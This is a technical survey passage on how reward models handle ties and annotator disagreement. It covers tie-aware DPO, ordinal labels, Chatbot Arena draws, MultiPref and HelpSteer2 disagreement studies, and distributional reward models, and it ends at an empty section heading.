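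If the treatment of ties changes every score difference by the same factor, developers can undo it by changing $\beta$ by that factor. For example, halving both the scores and $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. Under Rao-Kupper, the factor depends on the size of the difference, so no single $\beta$ corrects all the pairs.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* gives the exact distortion for the Rao-Kupper model. The theorem assumes that annotators who would have declared a tie, but have to name a winner, choose each response with equal probability. With unlimited data, the reward model learns to predict the resulting share of wins, which is the chance of a true win plus half the chance of a tie. Dividing that share by the matching share for the other response and taking the logarithm gives the learned difference $\hat\Delta$:

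$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so coin flips make a preference look weaker than it is. With $\nu=3$, a true difference of 0.1 becomes 0.075, a difference of 1 becomes 0.77 and a difference of 5 becomes 4.5. The reduction can never exceed $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, or 0.51 for $\nu=3$. This limit depends on Rao and Kupper's threshold. Under Davidson's model with $\nu=1$, coin flips reduce a difference of 5 to 2.5, and the reduction grows without limit as the true difference grows.

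Half a point can matter in practice. The paper cites an earlier project that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and averaged their score differences. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average was between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair, where a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, one reply asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Their average score difference was 0.0027, but the dataset lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

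The proposed remedy builds the distortion into the loss so that the reward model learns the undistorted difference. The added term works like the margin in Llama 2, except that its size depends on the current scores. The remedy requires a value for $\nu$, but forced choices give no direct evidence of how often people would have declared a tie. It also assumes that annotators break ties by coin flip, which is false wherever they follow a rule such as HelpSteer2's preference for the shorter response.

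### Half a label for a tie

Some researchers would not call the smaller difference a mistake. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as the share of the whole population that would prefer the first response. Annotators can answer on any scale between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, as long as their answers average out to that share. The researchers call this assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 article about a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was one pound off.

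On this definition, a learned difference of 0.50 in the Davidson example is correct, because it corresponds to a share of 62%, which matches the population's answers when each tie counts as half a win. Under ordinal feedback, scores only need to predict this balance of opinion, whereas *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* aims to recover a hidden quality that produces wins and ties.

The half-and-half label is less noisy than a coin flip. Suppose the true share is 80%. Forced choices produce a 1 in 80% of cases and a 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. Annotators who answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40% produce the same share with a variance of only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, for finite datasets, a finer scale never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. A finer scale therefore allows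 a tighter guarantee on unseen data.

In their experiments, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data. Replacing some clear pairs with tied ones, while keeping the total number of training pairs constant, also improved accuracy. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the answer a numerical value, but it asks annotators to estimate other people's preferences rather than report their own.

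### An experiment with tied translations

A University of Cambridge team ran the most detailed test of these ideas. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO and trained language models to translate and summarise.

For Chinese-to-English translation, the language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored each one against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as the winner when the training method needed one. For summaries, the team used existing human comparisons. They trained a model on all of them with ordinary DPO, then labelled the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties,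 or 15% of the data.

Ordinary DPO has no way to represent a tie, so it treated every tied pair as a win. The new versions used separate losses. For a clear pair, the Rao-Kupper version uses $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$, which is the Llama 2 loss with a fixed margin of about 1.10. For a tied pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

plus a constant, and it is lowest when $\Delta=0$. The Davidson version also pulls tied responses together, though less strongly. The team fixed the tie parameters at 3 and 1 and did not tune them.

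The table gives each method's best result over a range of $\beta$ values, with the KL divergence from the starting model at that point.

| Training | Translation score | KL | Summaries preferred to human ones | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, ties treated as wins | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper version, with ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
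| Davidson version, with ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

The translation figures leave out one run at $\beta=0.1$ that used only clear pairs. It had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the references and scored below the starting model's on a second metric.

Treating ties as wins lowered the translation score by half a point, out of a total gain of 5.5. Both tie-aware versions recovered the half point and stayed much closer to the starting model. The summarization results are noisier because a separate reward model judged each system on only 256 summaries, which gives each percentage a standard error of about three points. The methods' best scores are close, but their scores differ more at similar distances from the starting model. At a KL divergence of about 12, the tie-aware versions won around 68% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO on clear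 pairs won 64% at a divergence of 10 and 63% at 27.

The tied labels carried little information about which summary was better. When the team swapped winner and loser in every tied pair, ordinary DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions won 68.0% and 68.8% of comparisons at the same $\beta$.

The team explains the smaller distances with the formula for an ideal DPO policy. If people would prefer each of two responses half the time, the policy should keep the starting model's odds between them. A correctly labelled tie therefore discourages unnecessary change, whereas the ordinary DPO loss on the same pair keeps pushing the odds towards one response. In the translation runs, the score differences on tied pairs barely grew, and the model learned less from the clear pairs.

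Because the team set $\nu=1$, the Davidson version's loss is the same as that of DPO with ties labelled half-and-half and half the value of $\beta$, apart from a constant and an overall factor of two. Its success therefore does not require a new loss function, and much of the benefit may come from no longer labelling ties as wins.

### Strong preferences between tied translations

The team then tested whether the trained models could recognise ties, using 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of new translations. A pair counted as a tie if the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula gave a tie the highest probability, which with the parameters above means a score difference below 0.85 for Rao-Kupper or 1.39 for Davidson. Each cell gives the overall accuracy, then the accuracy on clear pairs and on tied pairs.

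| Rule | Training | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1.0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% (87.1, 33.1) | 52.8% (87.3, 18.3) | 50.1% (86.9, 13.3) |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, ties treated as wins | 67.0% (72.0, 62.1) | 57.5% (69.3, 45.7) | 51.5% (71.2, 31.9) |
| Rao-Kupper | Rao-Kupper version | 73.1% (74.5, 71.7) | 64.2% (73.2, 55.3) | 58.5% (73.4, 43.5) |
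| Davidson | DPO, clear pairs only | 65.3% (84.4, 46.3) | 57.4% (83.7, 31.0) | 53.6% (84.6, 22.6) |
| Davidson | DPO, ties treated as wins | 71.0% (59.1, 82.8) | 62.1% (58.3, 65.8) | 57.2% (62.3, 52.2) |
| Davidson | Davidson version | 73.8% (79.6, 67.9) | 66.8% (75.9, 57.8) | 62.7% (75.2, 50.3) |

Half of the pairs were ties, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Models trained only on clear pairs correctly classified most of the clear pairs but less than half of the ties. Adding ties to the training data helped even when ordinary DPO treated them as if one response had won, because tied responses then received more similar scores.

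The size of the mistakes is the most important result for reward models. At $\beta=0.1$, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average score difference of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 0.0 and 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. A score difference of 13 corresponds to a predicted win rate above 99.999% for one response. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, models trained only on clear pairs "overwhelmingly" gave ties a preference probability near 0 or 1.

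The classification figures suggest that "overwhelmingly" may be a little strong at this value of $\beta$. The Davidson rule recognised 46.3% of the ties, and those pairs must have had predicted preferences between 20% and 80%. At $\beta=1.0$ it recognised only 22.6%, so more than three quarters of the ties had a predicted preference stronger than 80% for one side. Removing ties from the training data still did not make the model neutral about them. It could strongly prefer one translation, in a direction that the BLEURT scores hardly explain.

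Something in the text must still determine that direction, and BLEURT may have missed a real difference in quality. No people judged the tied translations. BLEURT defined the ties, chose the winners and graded the finished translations, so its errors affect every stage of the experiment. The second metric, however, showed the same drop when ties counted as wins and nearly the same recovery.

### What the researchers counted as a tie

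The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper reports further gains over ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. The new tests defined ties differently, according to the team's conference slides. In translation, a tie was a pair that automatic metrics ranked in opposite orders. In mathematics, it was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts.

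Two correct solutions come closest to indifference among these definitions, if only the answer matters. Conflicting metrics look more like disagreement between annotators, or like incomparability if the metrics measure different qualities. The tie-aware losses treat all these pairs the same way, pulling the two scores in each pair together.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested another DPO variant based on Rao and Kupper's threshold. They used a smaller threshold of 0.5, at which equal responses tie only about 24% of the time. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall score. In one such pair, about the dancer Ninette de Valois, both replies gave the same facts in a different order and scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset marks one as preferred.

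The researchers trained two language models on 20,000 pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties, and report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO. It also did better when the training data had no ties. Without ties, the method's loss differs from DPO's only by a fixed margin on clear pairs, so part of the improvement doesn't come from learning from ties. The test set of 1,500 pairs from the same source excluded ties, so it tests whether training on tied pairs helps a model with clear ones.

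In most of these experiments, a metric or a language model decided what counted as a tie. The Cambridge team notes that guidelines for annotators usually don't allow ties, and that this may have made human preference data look more like the Bradley-Terry model. The results support keeping close pairs in training, provided the loss doesn't treat them as wins. They don't show whether the same losses would suit ties declared by people, some of which mean "cannot compare" and might need a separate label.

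### Questions with several right answers

A benchmark can avoid this difficulty by using questions designed to have several equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 such prompts in a set called Ties. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, with some help from AI models.

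The score combines two tests. A reward model should give every correct answer a higher score than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" scores of 9 and 4, and the wrong answer "pink" a score of 3. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap of 1 between "green" and "pink" is smaller than the gap of 5 between "red" and "green".

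Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on Ties ranged from 60.6 to 88.3 in June 2025. A Bradley-Terry reward model that they had built from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored highest, and their reward model from the 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.4. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers through a prompt, scored 85.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2. Stanford AIMS Lab's page of *RewardBench 2* results covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as a whole as not yet saturated.

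The high scores show that a reward model can give equally good answers similar rewards without a separate probability for ties. But these prompts are an easy case, because each has short answers that anyone can check. A reward model could do well on them and still strongly and arbitrarily prefer one of two long replies that people find equally helpful.

### What a draw means in a chatbot arena

People often declare ties in chatbot arenas. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. Arena's rating system treats a draw as both a win and a loss, which moves the two language models' ratings closer together.

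To test whether draws should be treated this way, the researchers left them out of the rating updates. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result before making any update. Across four rating systems, leaving out draws raised accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

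To find out what produces draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than average for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Models with similar ratings drew about as often as models further apart, though draws were slightly rarer among the 10% of pairs with the largest rating gaps.

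This last finding is weaker evidence against the classical tie models than it may seem. Suppose the stronger of two language models has an expected score of 64%, counting each draw as half a win. That is a gap of 100 points on the chess-style rating scale. Davidson's formula with $\nu=1$ then gives a draw rate of $2\times0.64\times0.36$, or 46%, compared with 50% for two equally strong models. Only a much larger gap would clearly lower the draw rate.

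Two language models of very different ability can both answer an easy question perfectly, and the resulting tie wrongly suggests that the models are equally able. But a reward model scores the answers, which are equally good, so these results give no reason to drop tied pairs from its training data. They do count against using one value of $\nu$ for every prompt, since people declare more ties on some kinds of question than on others.

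Arena had a separate button for "both are bad". Between May 2023 and August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Chen and colleagues followed pairs of language models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The "both are bad" share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose when the researchers compared votes by the same people over time, and controlling for question type did not remove the rise. They conclude that people had become harder to satisfy as better models appeared.

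The two buttons therefore record different judgments. A tie depends on the difference between two answers. In the model Chen and colleagues propose, a voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below a minimum standard, and that standard can rise. A half-and-half label would record only that neither answer won. The Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models can't distinguish two equally bad answers from two equally good ones, because adding the same number to both scores leaves every probability unchanged.

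## Disagreement between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Disagreement between annotators is visible only when several people judge the same pair of responses and their individual answers are published. Developers usually publish just one label per pair, but researchers have released every annotator's answer for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Others can use those answers to check what a reward model learns when people want different things.

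### Two populations behind a 60/40 vote

The Bradley-Terry model treats a split vote as noise around one true difference between the responses. If 60% of annotators choose response A and 40% choose response B, the best-fitting score difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

Two different populations can produce this 60–40 vote. In one, everyone is nearly indifferent and would pick A six times in ten. In the other, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each person answers once, the votes look the same and the score difference is 0.41 in both cases. Asking everyone again would distinguish the populations, because nearly indifferent people would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), while people with firm views would always repeat it.

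Many researchers still treat disagreement between annotators as noise. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, observe that some annotators like detailed explanations while others favour strict refusals, and they call the result noise in the training data.

Developers often resolve disagreements between annotators by majority vote before training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 3-to-2 vote then counts the same as a 5-to-0 vote.

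Across many similar pairs, training on the majority vote exaggerates a narrow preference, and adding annotators exaggerates it further. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more detailed reply on every pair. If three people vote on each pair, the detailed reply wins the majority on 65% of pairs, and the learned reward difference is 0.61. With five voters it is 0.77, and with fifteen it is 1.31. Training on every individual answer, or on the share of votes for each reply, gives 0.41 however many people vote.

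### What the annotators disagreed about

*Diverging Preferences* is the main study of the annotators' individual answers, and it uses only existing judgments. Michael Zhang and colleagues, including three of HelpSteer2's developers, presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
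| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What they did | chose a response as significantly or slightly better, or declared a tie | rated each response from 1 to 5 |
| Workforce | 189 people | about 1,000 people |
| Agreement (weighted Cohen's kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | about 39% | 24% |

For HelpSteer2, the researchers worked out preferences from the ratings, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. They also included the pairs that HelpSteer2's developers had filtered out for high disagreement.

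A pair has diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. The percentages therefore leave out the mildest disagreements, such as three slight preferences for A and one for B. That pair would count if any of the four preferences had been significant.

A larger group of annotators has more chances to disagree, so the gap between 39% and 24% does not show that MultiPref's annotators had more varied tastes. If each person independently picked the better response 80% of the time, four people would split on 59% of pairs and three on 48%.

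Milder disagreement is often about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. When two annotators disagreed about a pair, 63% of the time one had called it a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well.

To find out why annotators' preferences diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random examples from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the exact set of causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. One disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

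| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
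| Errors | Hallucinations, broken outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed factors such as style and personal preference in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who wants advice and someone who wants a quick answer could reasonably prefer different responses.

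Other requests had more than one sensible meaning. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Another user wanted a refried bean recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and the annotators had to choose between two poems.

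The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They find that factors such as complexity, verbosity and different readings of an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements.

### Reward models on agreed and divided pairs

The team trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's answer. Besides Bradley-Terry models, it trained regression models on HelpSteer2 to predict the 1-to-5 ratings directly. It then tested the models on pairs with different levels of agreement. "Agreed preference" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators declared a tie. "Strongly opposed" pairs are diverging pairs in which each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

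For the Bradley-Terry models, each figure is the average predicted probability that people prefer the response with the higher score. It measures the model's confidence, whether or not people agree with its choice. For the regression models, the figure is the average gap between the two predicted ratings.

| Training | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | All diverging pairs | Strongly opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
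| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, all answers | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, all answers | 0.718 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
| HelpSteer2, regression, majority | 0.811 | 0.412 | 0.706 | 0.834 |
| HelpSteer2, regression, all answers | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.573 | 0.692 |

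On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs that divided annotators than about pairs on which they agreed, and it was most confident about pairs on which their preferences were strongly opposed. On HelpSteer2, pairs that divided annotators had somewhat smaller score differences overall than pairs on which they agreed. The gap was narrower for strongly opposed pairs, and in the regression models those pairs had larger score differences than the agreed ones.

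Training on all the answers made the models less confident, as expected from the arithmetic of the 60/40 vote. On MultiPref, confidence fell almost equally for agreed and diverging pairs, to 0.669 and 0.663. The figure for diverging pairs is reasonable, since a three-to-one vote calls for 0.75 and a two-to-two vote for 0.50, but the figure for agreed pairs should have been much higher. The reward model had learned roughly how often people disagree, but it could not tell from the text which pairs they would disagree on.

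Part of the similarity may come from the definitions. A diverging pair must include at least one significant preference, while an agreed pair can consist entirely of slight ones. The responses in diverging pairs may therefore differ more visibly.

Two large public reward models did no better than guessing at spotting disagreement between annotators on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of responses with strong disagreement is ranked as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Because these models give each response one score, a smaller difference between the two scores counted as a sign of disagreement. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.494, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron had 0.400, which means that under Nemotron the pair with strong disagreement had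 the larger score difference about 60% of the time.

### How a reward model can learn the spread

The proposed alternative predicts two numbers for each response, an average reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that represents how much people differ about it. The difference between the rewards of A and B then follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

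Someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. During training, the team set $\rho$ higher when more annotators had declared a tie.

Fixed cut-offs map this distribution to the annotators' answers. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each answer is close to the share of annotators who gave it.

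Take two pairs whose average difference is zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the difference and the other with 3.

| Standard deviation | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 30.9% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give the two responses in each pair equal scores. Here the first pair looks like indifference and the second like a divided population. But the answers about one pair determine only the combined spread, not whether people differ about A, about B or about both.

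For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the predicted chances of a 1 and a 5 are both high. The next table compares the methods, with accuracy measured against every annotator's choice.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
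| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all answers | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-spread method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | — | — | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset. The new mean-and-spread method achieved this gain on MultiPref without losing accuracy. But with an AUROC of 0.615, the model orders the two pairs wrongly 38% of the time, so it is a weak detector of disagreement. The earlier method used only the direction of each preference and ignored ties and grades, which may be one reason it did worse.

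Although the classifier detected disagreement only weakly, Zhang and colleagues found a use for it on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' prompts. They examined the 50 prompts the classifier rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the grading model always favored compliance. Another eight prompts were unclear. A model asked the user for clarification on six of these, and lost on five. A model whose developer wants it to refuse or ask for clarification when people disagree would score badly on such prompts.

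### Distributions and grades in 2026

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that knowing only which response people chose is not enough to learn the spread. A mean-and-spread model predicts those choices only from the difference between the two responses' averages divided by their combined spread, so doubling every average and every spread leaves the predictions unchanged. *Diverging Preferences* prevents this rescaling by setting the cut-offs between grades at 0.5 and 1.5, which fixes the unit.

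Their own solution adds two quality thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and asks whether each response exceeds them. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of people who would put the response above each threshold. Then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people would put a response above 0 and 16% would put it above 2, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1, but the spread is 2.

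Fang and colleagues report better results than their baselines on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In practice, their threshold labels came from other reward models or language-model judges. One automatic score per response can help set the scale, but it cannot show how people would split around a threshold, so information about human disagreement had to come from the vote shares.

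*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for a fixed set of grades. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than a grade drawn for B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t).$$

Such a model can represent two camps by making high and low grades likely and middle grades rare, which a single normal curve cannot do. But ordinary preference labels aren't enough to determine when it should. Suppose A always gets a 5, and B gets a 4 with probability 60% and a 6 with probability 40%. Now suppose instead that B always gets a 5, and A gets a 9 with probability 60% and a 1 with probability 40%. A wins 60% of the time in both cases, although people differ widely about A in the second.

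The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models in the comparison. Those scores show that a model can predict grades without losing accuracy, but they are not evidence that the predicted spread matches disagreement between people.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) directly compares predicted distributions with the repeated ratings in HelpSteer2. The ratings often formed separate clusters or fell at opposite extremes instead of varying slightly around an average, and MultiPref showed a similar pattern. This is evidence against treating ratings as one true reward plus modest noise. But each response has only three to five ratings, so some apparent clusters will be due to chance.

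### How much of the disagreement is error?

Huang and colleagues assume instead that every pair has one hidden true preference, which some annotators report more reliably than others. Their method estimates the true preferences, measures how often each annotator matches them, and uses those rates to improve the estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. It drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

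This makes sense if dissenters are careless, but if they have different tastes, the method can wrongly rate a minority as unreliable. If the same five people judge every pair, and three always prefer the longer response while two always prefer the shorter, the method would probably infer that longer is truly better and rate the other two people as unreliable. It would then treat a consistent 3-to-2 split as near-consensus. Huang and colleagues say that they do not mean the inferred preference as a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation still favours whichever group determines that preference.

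The taxonomy gives some support to the error view. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, and an annotator may have missed a false statement. *Poolwise* (2026) puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator, judged against the others, at 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness. If taste were the main source of disagreement, annotators would probably agree noticeably more about correctness than about helpfulness.

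Disagreements in the other categories could also be errors, because researchers assigned the causes afterwards by reading the pairs. If one response is much longer, length is a plausible explanation for a split vote, even if one annotator was tired and would have answered differently the next day. Testing this requires asking the same annotator to judge the pair again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of responses to their own past questions, then judge the same pairs again after three days with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. Some of the remaining answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals.

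If people never chose a tie, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that each person picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree 68% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts agreed on a similar 71.4% of comparisons on average. The tasks differ and the repeat test was small, but agreement of around 70% does not prove that people want different things. The experts agreed more about law than about the arts, which could reflect differences in taste, but reports on the arts may also be harder to judge.

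People can be inconsistent even about trivial content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had probably formed a view on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

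Such inconsistency can bias ratings instead of averaging out like random noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also note that repeat tests miss disagreement over what a criterion means. One person may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may always take it to mean "emotionally supportive", and both will give consistent answers.

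## One score for groups that want different things

Annotators who disagree about one pair of responses may disagree about others in the same way, because they belong to groups that want different things. A reward model trained on everyone's judgments together can then give the higher score to the response that most annotators rejected, even if every annotator answers carefully.

Suppose 60% of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Many people chosen at random each compare two of the replies, and every pair comes up equally often. The table shows their answers and the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model.

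| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first although three in five people prefer A, and more data would not change this ranking. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal language model's odds of writing B rather than A are about 21 times those of the starting model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same case with five people and three colours. Red ranks above blue even though blue is the favourite of three of the five, a result the paper calls counterintuitive.

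### Why scores follow average wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces such results to hidden context, meaning any information that affects an annotator's judgment but is not given to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the question they were answering. In the paper's opening scenario, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

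They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons scores one option above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the other options. The count is named after the voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French scholar. In the example, B wins 100% of its comparisons with C and 40% of those with A, so its Borda count is 70%. A's is 60% and C's is 20%.

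The proof uses the point at which the loss is lowest. There, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which for option $a$ means

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

Each option's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average. A's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% average 60%, and its actual win rate was 60% against both opponents. The higher-scoring of two options also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent they share, and a better than even chance of beating the other. So ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

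The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of sampling each pair, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every option. It still holds if developers penalise large squared scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) restates it for unequal sampling, provided that both responses in a pair come independently from the same pool and the best-fitting scores are finite. The paper also traces the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses in the order the theorem gives.

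### The other replies in the pool

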